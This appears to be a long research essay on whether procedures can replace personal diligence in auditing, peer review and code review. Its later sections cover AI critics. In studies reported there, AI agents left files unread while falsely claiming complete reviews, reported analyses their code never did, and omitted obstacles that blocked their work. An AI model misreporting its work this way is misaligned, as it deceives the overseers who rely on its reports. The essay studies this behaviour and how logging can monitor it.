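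The same could happen to an auditor who has to document tests and also think about how a manager might be hiding something. Only the documentation is measurable. Let B₁ be the value to the firm of another hour of documentation, B₂ the value of another hour of thinking, and s the hours of thinking that the auditor gives up for each extra hour of documentation. If the firm can measure documentation perfectly, the best bonus per hour in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is

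B₁ − s × B₂

With B₁ = $100, B₂ = $150 and s = 0.8, this comes to −$20. The firm should not pay a bonus for documentation, even though documentation is valuable and easy to measure.

In a stricter version of the model, the worker has no preference about how to split effort between the measured and unmeasured parts of the work, and the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. Any bonus for the measured part then draws all the effort to it, so a fixed wage is best. But a fixed wage works only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, since they may enjoy it up to a point. If the auditor did not care at all, a fixed wage would produce no thinking either. The model relies on some inner motivation for the part of checking that nobody can measure, and offers no replacement for it.

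Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. A journal does something similar when it has a separate person check a paper's reporting and leaves the referees to judge the science.

Some evidence from auditing and code review fits their warning. Audit firms measure hours more easily than quality, and many Irish auditors admitted to signing off steps early. When a software company set a target for accepted changes, reviewers approved far more changes without comment. Neither case isolates the effect of the measure, because the auditors and reviewers also had too little time.

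In Gujarat, the bonus depended only on pollution readings, although auditors also had to recommend ways for factories to pollute less. Duflo and colleagues did not test whether that advice got worse. The bonus formula also averaged the gaps between auditors' readings and the re-measurements, so a reading that was too high could offset one that was too low.

But auditors do not seem to have simply moved their effort from factories without re-checks to those with them. Auditors who had recently been re-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, though not clearly more accurately at factories under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues think these auditors had realised that factories under the old system might be re-checked too. If so, uncertainty about where the next check will fall can protect some of the work an organisation does not measure.

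Another objection is that payment weakens people's own wish to do the job well. Brazel and colleagues' isolated reward did lower scepticism, but apparently by making auditors think about the risk to themselves, which is somewhat different from weakening their motivation. The Gujarat result is only partly reassuring, because the old system had rewarded leniency for years and auditors may have had little inner motivation left to lose. A clearer test would be to pay careful, well-motivated checkers for accuracy, stop the payments, and see whether they found fewer faults than before the payments began.

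## Whether careful people still do better under the same procedure

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at factories where they earned more for accurate readings, so rules can change how people check without replacing them. But two auditors under the same rules may still work differently, and if the more careful one keeps finding more problems, the rules have not fully replaced care.

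### What full replacement would look like

Suppose researchers measure how conscientious each code reviewer is, assign a loose or a tight procedure at random, and count the planted faults each reviewer finds. Let C be the reviewer's conscientiousness, in standard deviations above or below the average, and let R be 1 for the tight procedure and 0 for the loose one. The detection rate is then roughly

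a + b × C + c × R + d × C × R

On a graph of detection rate against conscientiousness, each procedure gives a line. The slope is b under the loose procedure and b + d under the tight one, while c is how much the tight procedure helps an average reviewer. Statisticians call d the interaction. If the tight procedure partly replaces conscientiousness, d is negative and its line is flatter. If it replaces conscientiousness completely, b + d is zero and the line is level. With the invented values a = 40, b = 10, c = 10 and d = −8, the detection rates are:

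| Reviewer's conscientiousness | Loose procedure | Tight procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 30% | 48% |
| Average | 40% | 50% |
| One standard deviation above average | 50% | 52% |

A psychological theory predicts the flatter line. Dalal, Meyer and colleagues (2012) explain it with traffic lights in *Dissecting Situational Strength*. A red light is a "strong" situation because nearly everyone stops, whatever their temperament. A yellow light is a "weak" one because daring drivers speed up and cautious ones brake. Four things make a situation at work strong: clear instructions, consistent instructions, limits on what people may decide for themselves, and serious consequences.

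Even a clear checklist can conflict with other things a manager asks for. Dalal and colleagues describe a study by Hochwarter and others in which conscientiousness predicted performance among employees who saw an average or high level of office politics, but hardly at all among those who saw little. A company that requires a review of every change but also wants twice as many changes accepted may leave each reviewer to decide which demand to take seriously, even if its written rules are strict.

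### Tightly and loosely constrained jobs

The most direct test compares occupations. Meyer, Dalal and Bonaccio (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation into the moderating effects of situational strength*, combined earlier studies of conscientiousness and job performance and found a weaker link in occupations with stronger situations. The predicted correlation with overall performance ranged from 0.09 in the strongest situations to 0.23 in the weakest. For task performance, which is closer to finding faults, it ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. Subway drivers and nuclear equipment technicians were among the most constrained occupations, and curators and poets were among the least.

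The exact figures are slightly uncertain. Meyer and colleagues published a three-page *Erratum* (2012), and Dalal and colleagues give 0.24 instead of 0.23.

Correlations this small are easier to grasp as a bet. Pick two people at random from the same occupation. If both traits and performance follow a bell curve, the more conscientious one performs better with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For task performance, the figure is 52% in the most constrained occupations and 56% in the least constrained. Both are close to the 50% that full replacement would give, so even in the least constrained occupations there was little for rules to replace. The true differences are probably somewhat larger, because questionnaires measure conscientiousness imperfectly.

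Judge and Zapata (2015), in *The Person–Situation Debate Revisited*, examined what weakens the link between conscientiousness and performance. They took 114 studies of conscientiousness, covering 19,607 workers, and used a US database of occupations to score how much discretion each job gave the worker and how much depended on the result. Conscientiousness predicted performance better in jobs with more freedom and variety (coefficient 0.30, standard error 0.12), but high stakes made no measurable difference (0.02, standard error 0.11). The study therefore did not find what we would expect if serious consequences made everyone careful, which is that conscientiousness would matter less in high-stakes jobs, such as surgeon or ship captain, than in low-stakes ones, such as usher.

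Judge and Zapata expected conscientiousness to matter most in jobs that demand attention to detail, which in their data include auditing and air traffic control, but it mattered less there. Perhaps careless people rarely enter or stay in such jobs. All the job characteristics together explained only a fifth of the variation between studies.

These two analyses probably share many studies, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first. Neither found a kind of work in which conscientiousness clearly stopped mattering. *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups*, which pools 539 studies and 89,639 workers, found that conscientiousness predicted performance in all nine occupational groups, including the military and skilled trades.

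A more recent study, Sousa and Coelho's *Do Personality Traits Matter for Safety Behaviour?* (2026), is closer to the question of following procedures. It surveyed 268 workers in various jobs and found that conscientiousness was less closely related to safe behaviour among those who thought their safety training was effective. Its method is weaker, though, because the workers described their personality, behaviour and training in the same online questionnaire, and nobody observed them at work.

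### Whether rules make people act alike

If tight rules reduce the effect of personality by making people behave alike, behaviour should vary less under them. *Situational Strength Interactions* (Keeler, Kong and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 132 articles that relied on this idea, 100 of which allowed a comparison. Behaviour usually varied about as much in strong situations, such as those with tight rules, as in weak ones. Where there was a difference, behaviour often varied more in the strong situations.

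Li, Balliet and colleagues (2024) did find the expected narrowing in *Revisiting situational strength*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 25,670 people. In the experiments it covers, people choose between their own gain and the group's. With so few choices, a strong incentive can push nearly everyone towards the same one, whereas a code reviewer who has to open every file can still read the files in many different ways.

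*Unlocking Personality*, Li's 2025 doctoral thesis on dishonesty for money, found that a strong situation may even amplify differences between people when it also gives them an opportunity to express a trait. Audit sign-offs may work like this. A rule that demands a signature for every step gives a dishonest or exhausted junior a new opportunity to sign falsely. Many of the Irish auditors had done so at some point, while others said they never had.

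### Reviewers with good records and no obvious reason for them

Some journals grade every peer review they receive. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 regular reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* about their background and compared the answers with editors' ratings of their 2,856 reviews. Editors used a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was satisfactory.

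Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a funded project did not predict better reviews, but working at a university hospital and having finished training within the past ten years did. Even with every variable included, the model predicted review quality poorly. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, it would have picked the acceptable one 52% of the time. The figure was 53% for telling excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

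Those figures look too low for the paper's own odds ratios. Reviewers at university hospitals had 2.14 times the odds of writing an acceptable review. If they wrote 57% of the reviews, which was their share of the reviewers, they would have written about 58% of the acceptable ones and 39% of the unacceptable ones. Knowing only where a reviewer worked should then give

0.5 + (0.58 − 0.39) / 2 = 0.59

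or 59%. Still, an editor could do little with that.

We can't conclude that diligence explains the remaining differences in review quality. Callaham and Tercier suggest that good reviewing may depend on scepticism, thoroughness, motivation or a talent for spotting weak designs, but they measured none of these. The differences also reflect how hard the manuscript was, how well it matched the reviewer's expertise, and how generous the editor felt. A referee may catch a flaw because she made the same mistake in her own trial, which is neither training nor diligence and would not show up in a survey.

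Time spent reviewing is the closest thing to diligence that researchers have measured. Callaham and Tercier describe a study of 420 manuscripts at the BMJ, where the hours reviewers reported spending did not predict the quality of their reviews. Younger age and training in statistics or epidemiology did, but together they explained only 2% of the variation. Time is a poor measure of care, though, because a struggling reviewer may take longer than a skilled one.

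Callaham and Tercier advise rating all reviews and tracking which reviewers do well. Their journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly scored 1 or 2. With this procedure, editors can find good reviewers without knowing what makes them good, but they must be able to recognise a good review.

### Scepticism as a separate trait

Trait scepticism, a lasting tendency to question what one is told and wait for evidence, may matter most in auditing, and a conscientious person can lack it. A dutiful junior might ask the tractor company's manager why sales jumped in December, write down his answer word for word and finish the file on time without wondering whether he was lying. A disorganised colleague who distrusts the manager might call the customers to check his answer.

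A study that found no link between auditors' conscientiousness and the frauds they caught would therefore not show that their character was irrelevant. Differences in sceptical behaviour would also be hard to attribute to character alone, because how much scepticism auditors show depends partly on how supervisors reward it.

### Personality and bugs found

Code review is a good place to test whether personality affects performance, because researchers can plant bugs and count how many each reviewer finds. Few researchers have run such tests. *A large-scale, in-depth analysis of developers' personalities in the Apache ecosystem* (2019) lists 11 studies of software engineers that used the Big Five traits. They covered topics such as team satisfaction and pair programming, and none was about finding faults in review.

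In *Does Personality Matter?*, Devito da Cunha and Greathead (2007) counted the bugs people found, but they assessed personality with the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into types and does not measure conscientiousness directly. They gave 64 second-year students at Newcastle University 282 lines of Java containing 16 bugs, and gave more credit for finding the harder ones. Students who leaned towards "intuition" (taking in information through imagination rather than concrete facts) did significantly better. Those who also preferred to make decisions logically averaged 9.1, compared with 6.1 for everyone else.

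The scale closest to conscientiousness, which separates orderly planners from flexible, spontaneous people, had no significant relationship with the score. This is weak evidence that orderliness doesn't matter, because a study of 64 people has only about a 45% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.23, the highest that Meyer and colleagues reported. The positive result is also uncertain, because testing four scales gives a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Devito da Cunha and Greathead add that the successful students may simply have enjoyed the task more and tried harder, even though everyone was offered prizes. In that case, their personality affected their scores through effort rather than a special gift for reading code.

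Other studies suggest that ability matters. Davila and Nunes describe an experiment in which reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding faults spread across several parts of the code. A reviewer who cannot keep three functions in mind at once will miss such a fault however much they care.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, changed the size of inspection teams and the number and order of their sessions. None of this significantly affected the share of defects found, although some combinations made inspections take much longer. A lot of variation remained unexplained. According to Krutauz and colleagues, Porter's work led to the conclusion that reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found. So the people mattered more than these rules, but mainly because of what they knew. Other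 kinds of rules can matter a great deal, as the instruction to look for security faults did.

### Selection and supervisors' ratings

Subway drivers differ from poets in far more than how strictly they have to follow rules. Employers may screen out careless drivers, and careless drivers may lose their jobs. The remaining drivers then resemble one another in conscientiousness, which lowers the correlation even if the line is as steep as before. If u is the spread of conscientiousness among the people who stay, as a fraction of the original spread, a correlation of r falls to

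u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

With r = 0.23 and u = 0.5, the result is 0.12. Halving the spread would account for about four-fifths of the drop from 0.23 to 0.09, even if procedure had no effect. Selection that strict seems unlikely in most jobs, but milder selection could still explain part of the drop. Callaham and Tercier's reviewers had also been selected, and only 7% of their reviews were unsatisfactory.

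Many studies of personality at work measure performance by supervisors' ratings. A supervisor can easily see who arrives on time and keeps tidy files, but can't see faults that nobody found, so a conscientious auditor may get a good rating without detecting more errors. Consistent with this concern, Judge and Zapata found that conscientiousness and the other traits generally predicted objective measures of performance less well than subjective ones. Bias in the ratings could also distort the comparison between jobs if supervisors rely more on their general impression of a person when the work has no fixed steps to check.

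### Care in writing the procedure

Even if careful and careless reviewers do equally well under the same procedure, their results may still depend on how conscientious its author was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful engineer writes a review checklist covering eight of the ten common kinds of fault, and a careless one writes a checklist covering five. If every reviewer finds exactly what is on the list, the reviewers' own conscientiousness makes no difference, but those using the careful engineer's list find three more kinds of fault. A company could then do without careful reviewers, but it would still need at least one careful author.

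The procedure would also need someone to keep the list up to date. Software changes, and a list that covered eight kinds of fault last year may cover only six now. Reviewers who do only what the list requires have no reason to point this out. In surgery, the teams that added items after an incident had someone who noticed what was missing and took the trouble to add it.

An experiment could test both effects by having careful and careless people write the checklists as well as use them. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.09 from one of 0.23, researchers would need about 760 reviewers under each procedure. That is about 1,500 in all, compared with 607 in the BMJ's test with planted errors.

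## Procedures given to AI critics

To isolate the effect of a procedure, researchers need checkers that are otherwise identical. AI models, unlike people, come close to this, because one model can review the same file a hundred times, with and without a checklist, with no memory of earlier reviews. An AI critic is a model that people use to find faults in code, text, research or another model's output. Its scaffold is everything they arrange around it: the prompt, required steps, repeated runs and tools.

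### Where AI critics lose faults

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI critics on 1,000 changes to open-source programs. Each change had introduced a bug that developers later fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged and missed the other half. The critic received the change and a copy of the project but was not told that there was a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and a bug counted as found if it was among the first five.

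Six leading models opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and named the bug in 56.2%. If a rule had made every run open the right file, and the additional runs had gone as well as the others, detection would have risen only to about

0.562 / 0.956 = 58.8%

If the models had recognised the bug every time they commented on the right file, their detection rate would have risen to 80.2%. Most misses came after the models had looked in the right place, as with missed lung nodules on chest films.

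Some diagnoses were wrong because the models trusted the author. In a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described its intended behavior. In a change to Elasticsearch, a search engine, Claude Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A rule about which files to open would not have prevented either mistake.

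A model doesn't get tired or bored, which removes one reason people miss things, but it still does worse on larger changes. The odds of finding the bug fell by about 41% with each standard deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. Some of what looks like fatigue when people review a long change may therefore be due to the difficulty of the task.

Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, found 71.9% of the bugs. The human figure is 50% because Yang and colleagues took half of the bugs from those that people had caught. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody noticed. The totals are therefore less informative than the kinds of bug found, where people were better than the models at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems.

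### Reviews that leave files unread

In Yang and colleagues' test, the change itself pointed to the right files. When a critic has to work through a whole folder, it often doesn't open everything. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five such tasks, including a security audit, a set of mathematical proofs and a decision on whether a payments service was ready for release. Each model could take in all the files at once. The researchers planted faults in the files and checked each run's log to see what the model had read.

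The models left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), even though reading a single line counted as opening a file. In 409 of those runs the final report falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the gap. It mentioned the gap in the remaining 152, or 13% of all runs. The surgical records in Copenhagen were misleading in much the same way.

Critics missed 58% of the planted faults in runs where they falsely claimed a complete review, compared with 32% in runs where they had opened every file. They missed even more, 77%, in runs where they admitted a gap, partly because many of those runs involved proofs, where the faults were hard to find, but a reader of such a report at least knows that someone should look again. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that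 simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-checked fixes that AI agents had recorded as done, and 40% of the claims about code failed, though the study covered only ten claims in all. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that reported cataloguing 44 passages from two historical texts as a robustness check, although its code contained no such catalogue. An AI grader gave the report full marks without checking the code.

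A critic can also leave out the reason a step failed. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

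Companies can monitor AI critics in a way that hospitals usually can't monitor staff, because the software that runs the model can log every file it opens. The software could also refuse to accept a report until the log is complete. This might help a good deal in Smyth and colleagues' tasks, where the models reported a planted fault 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. But a model can open a file without reading all of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 18% read fewer than half the lines.

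### Searching beyond the instructions

Motivated diligence can be defined by behaviour, which avoids the hard question of whether a model wants anything. A critic is motivated in this sense if it keeps looking for faults after doing everything its instructions require, and if what it does next depends on what it has found. Working longer is not enough, because a critic could read the same file ten times. Researchers could test for motivated diligence by planting one fault that a checklist covers and another that it does not, then counting how often a critic finishes the checklist and goes on to find the second fault.

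Yang and colleagues did not run that test, but some of their transcripts show the behaviour. Reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the program on some of them, and reported that the program found the video's ID on only two of nine livestream pages. In most runs, the models did less checking of this kind. On average, they spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code.

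Models also differ in how long they keep working. The median run lasted about 35 steps for Claude Opus 5 and 17 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 found 72% of the bugs and GPT-5.6 Sol found 57%. Longer runs may explain part of the difference, but Claude Opus 5 may also be better at understanding code.

A user can set a model's effort directly, which a manager can't do with a bored reviewer. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, from its lowest effort setting to its highest increased its bug detection rate from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. An organisation can therefore buy from a model part of what it hopes to get from motivated people, though each extra bug found gets expensive.

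Asking for thoroughness is much cheaper. The standard prompt in Yang and colleagues' test encouraged models to report only important findings. A second prompt asked for comprehensive ones:

| Model | Bugs found, standard prompt | Bugs found, comprehensive prompt | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 60% | 2.4, then 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 63% | 3.1, then 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 64% | 2.8, then 4.7 |
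| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 71% | 6.3, then 10.0 |

The prompt helped every model except the one that already searched longest, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 16 points to 11. The two GPT models probably improved because the new prompt got them to report possible bugs they had been noticing but leaving out, which filled more of the five places that counted. They were not searching harder, since they read less text with the new prompt than with the old one, and their top-ranked finding was only slightly more likely to be the bug. The smaller gap may therefore not show that a procedure partly replaced diligence.

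Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, found a similar effect. They asked a model either for the single most important issue in a piece of code or for every issue, using a list of fault types as a guide. When asked for every issue, the model made comments that led to exactly the change the human developers had made in 22% of cases, up from 17%, but someone would have to read three times as many comments. This is a strict measure, since the human reviewers' own comments led to the same change in only 36% of cases.

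### A long protocol against one sentence

In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) tested whether a good review procedure matters more than a powerful model and found evidence that it does not. Under Kwon's protocol, the critic reviews four topics (design, security, the code's contract with other programs, and maintainability), then challenges its own findings and withdraws the weak ones. Kwon compared this protocol with a single-sentence request for all design and security defects, with a grade and a line number for each.

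The protocol looked better at first. A quality engineer had found eight faults in five files, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully identified two of them with the protocol and none with the sentence. With partial matches counted, the protocol scored five and the sentence four. But Kwon had run both reviews in one session, with the protocol first, and the person grading them knew which was which. When Kwon repeated the test three times in separate sessions, with a grader who didn't know which method had produced each review, the protocol scored 6 out of 24 and the sentence 5 out of 24, so the sentence's original zero was probably mostly bad luck.

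Kwon then wrote down the design and decision rule before running a larger test. The test used two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, on 13 files with 16 known faults. Each combination of model and method reviewed every faulty file three times and seven repaired files once, for a total of 184 runs. A model from another family graded the results without knowing which method had produced them.

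| Scoring | Protocol compared with one sentence | Stronger model compared with weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (partial matches count) | −7.3 points (−14.6 to −1.0) | +5.2 points (−2.1 to 13.5) |
| Strict (full matches only) | −6.3 points (−15.6 to 2.1) | +16.7 points (7.3 to 26.0) |

Each method had 96 chances to find a fault (16 faults, three runs and two models), so on lenient scoring the protocol found seven fewer. Kwon's official verdict was "cannot decide", because the decision rule did not cover a protocol that made results worse. Under strict scoring, the weaker model with the protocol scored 22.9 points below the stronger model with a one-sentence instruction, so for these faults a better model helped more than a better procedure.

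The evidence is limited because it comes from one author, Kwon, and one family of models. Four of the 16 faults were almost never found by either method, which leaves about 12 that could show a difference. When Kwon repeated the test with the previous generation of models, the protocol's disadvantage was 3.1 points and could have been due to chance. The protocol is also about 54 kilobytes long, far longer than the sentence it was compared with, and its length alone may have distracted the models. Or the models may have withdrawn genuine faults when they challenged their own findings. In a separate comparison the protocol had produced 45 findings and the sentence 64, which would fit that explanation. Still, the negative result is easier to believe because Kwon had developed the protocol and had reason to hope it would work.

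Three of the quality engineer's eight faults were in a document. One was a passage that appeared to be cut off. Neither method found any of the three in any run. But the sentence asked for design and security defects, and the protocol's four topics did not include the quality of the writing. The models may have missed these faults because they were not told to look for them, like the reviewers whom Braz and colleagues did not tell to look for security problems.

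In another small test by Kwon, a task came with a secondary duty. Two models overlooked the duty in all six runs, and neither a prompt to verify their own work nor standing instructions changed that. In the incident that inspired the test, someone found the omission by inspecting the files.

### Checklists for AI judges

AI models are also used to rate answers to questions. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested eight models with six ways of writing a checklist. The models either picked the better of two answers or scored one answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the results with human judgements.

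They also tried using checklists selectively. A model judged each case ten times without a checklist, and was given one only if its verdicts were inconsistent. This would be hard to do with people, who would remember their first verdict. When the models chose between two answers, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations, compared with the two or three expected by chance. When the models scored single answers, it made no significant difference in any combination.

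The checklists may not be the only cause of that failure. Human raters agreed more than 90% of the time on which of two answers was better, but their scores for single answers were only moderately correlated (0.35 for easy tasks and 0.52 for hard ones), so a judge couldn't match those scores closely. No method of writing checklists was best for every model. The models are now old, and most were small, so newer ones may need checklists less.

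Later results are inconclusive. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) used GPT-5 to score 100 pairs of answers with checklists. The answer that people preferred scored higher in 75 pairs and lower in 10, and the rest tied. With a second kind of checklist, it scored higher in 70 and lower in 16. Both results are far better than guessing, but GPT-5 might have preferred the same answers without a checklist. On 100 author replies to peer reviews, checklist scores correlated only weakly with the reviewers' ratings of the papers (0.19 to 0.27).

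### Running the review again

A model can be made to repeat a review for the price of running it again, whereas human reviewers resent doing the same job twice. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) had models review 174 changes with one known bug each, then criticise and revise their own reviews. All four models found more bugs after revising. GPT-5.2's gain averaged about four percentage points and could have been chance. GPT-5 mini, the weaker model, gained about ten and caught up with it, with both finding roughly a third of the bugs. A gap of 17 points remained between them in the share of comments worth reading.

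Independent copies add less than the simple formula for several checkers would suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3% of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' test. If five copies missed bugs independently, at least one of them would find

1 − 0.427^5 = 98.6%

When another agent merged five reviews into one list, the first five findings included 62% of the bugs, at more than five times the cost of a single review. Merging may have lost some bugs, but even the first ten findings included only 65%. The five reviews mostly missed the same bugs.

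A rule can also make a critic keep checking. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, had Claude agents check about 7,150 lines of written instructions for inconsistencies, fixed what they found, and repeated the audit until a round found nothing. The nine rounds found 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 defects. Stopping after the sixth round, which found only one, would have missed five more. Some later defects may have come from the fixes, and Calboreanu improved the audit along the way, so the numbers don't show how much repetition alone achieved. Calboreanu now recommends continuing until two rounds in a row find nothing, since one clean round may be luck.

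### Review by a different model

If copies of a model share blind spots, a different model might catch errors they miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by a model from another developer together found 56.7%.

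That is a substantial gain for the same number of reviews, but the other model may just have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the best outside model, GPT-5.4, and a cheaper outside model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also had to discard one set of baseline reviews because 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files, so nobody could confirm that they were genuine.

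Other studies give less reason to think that using different models helps much. In Yang and colleagues' test, the combined reviews from three different models found 60% of the bugs, compared with 61% for three copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such overlap matters for AI judges choosing between two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their votes carry about as much information as

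n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Unlike the earlier study, this one found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company. Adding weaker open models brought more independent information, but on one of the two datasets the larger group's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models. A judge who is often wrong in original ways is of limited use.

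A reviewer can also make correct work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed them. The reviewer could not run the code, and its revised version replaced the original.

| Writer | Reviewer | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong solutions fixed | Correct solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
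| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

A test that counted only the faults fixed would have shown a benefit in every row. Let w be the share of solutions that are wrong, f the share of wrong ones that the reviewer fixes, and b the share of correct ones that it breaks. Review helps only if w × f is greater than (1 − w) × b, or in other words if

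w > b / (f + b)

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed 30% of the wrong ones and broke 12% of the correct ones. At those rates, review would increase the number of correct solutions only if at least 29% of Claude's solutions were wrong, and only 9% were. The threshold is rough because it relies on ten wrong solutions, but it suggests that a review procedure that works well on poor drafts can become harmful as the drafts improve.

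Using a different model as the reviewer explains little of this pattern. GPT-5.5 achieved most of the improvement by reviewing its own work. Claude's unreviewed solutions were slightly better than GPT-5.5's solutions reviewed by Claude, and cost half as much. In ordinary code review, the reviewer comments and the author decides what to change, which should prevent some of the damage, as would running the tests.

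### The case for ending human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that AI agents can already do everything human reviewers do, faster and more cheaply, and that companies should stop requiring a person to approve routine changes. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code that a named person must legally answer for. The paper contains no new experiment, so its argument depends on the evidence it cites.

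Much of that evidence is about fixing bugs rather than finding them. Monperrus points out that agents can fix more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, but those agents are told that a bug exists. In a test that Pereira and colleagues built from SWE-bench bugs, critics that weren't told what was wrong found only about a third of them. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that newer models do much better, but finding a bug is still a different skill from fixing one.

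He also relies on studies of the quality of AI comments, but an AI can make good comments and still be poor at detecting bugs. In Pereira and colleagues' test, 78% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8% of the known bugs. He calls AI reviews "deterministic", but when Song ran the same model twice, only about half of the combined findings appeared in both sessions.

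His criticism of human review is stronger. He argues that people can't keep up with AI-written code and end up approving it without real scrutiny. That fits what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where reviewers approved most of the extra changes without comment. Requiring human sign-off in such conditions may add little scrutiny. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that elsewhere, 61% of about 33,600 AI-written changes had no recorded review, and its counts imply that a person left a recorded review on only 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a trace. However, developers seem to trust AI reviewers less than human ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that they adopted 16.6% of the AI's suggestions, a significantly smaller share than of human suggestions.

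Monperrus also predicts that human reviewers will add less as AI improves. In Yang and colleagues' data, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47.7% of the bugs in February 2026. Adding the bugs people had caught brings the total to 68.2%, so people contributed 20.5 points. In July, Claude Opus 5 found 71.9%, and people brought the total to 82.1%. Their contribution had halved in five months, to 10.2 points, and newer models have probably reduced it further.

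Ten bugs in a hundred is still a lot for a bank or a hospital. The models also did as much as 25.5% worse on a large company's private code, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the whole project, but that difference explained only about a fifth of the drop. The models may have seen some of the open-source projects in training, in which case the public results overstate their ability. Yang and colleagues conclude that companies should leave review entirely to AI only for small changes with little at stake. Since Monperrus would keep people for high-risk changes, the two papers disagree mainly about how many changes count as routine.

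Deciding which changes people should review is itself difficult. Monperrus wants agents to call in a person when they are uncertain, but in the Selenium case every model accepted the author's explanation, so none would have had an obvious reason to flag it for a person. He also suggests requiring several models to agree to approve a change, which wouldn't have caught that bug either. A company could learn how often such bugs get through by having people re-check a random share of the changes that AI approved, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

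## Review steps and assigned responsibility in teams of AI agents

A single AI critic may leave files unread, but it is assigned the whole job. When a company splits a job among several AI agents, the finished product can fail even if each agent does its part correctly and another agent approves the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether review steps prevent such failures and whether making one agent responsible for the result works better.

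### A sepsis program built by one agent or nine

The agents' main task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They got 400 example records, and the researchers scored the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000.

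No program can do both. If it treats n of the 100 patients, the average cost in dollars is

500 + 35n

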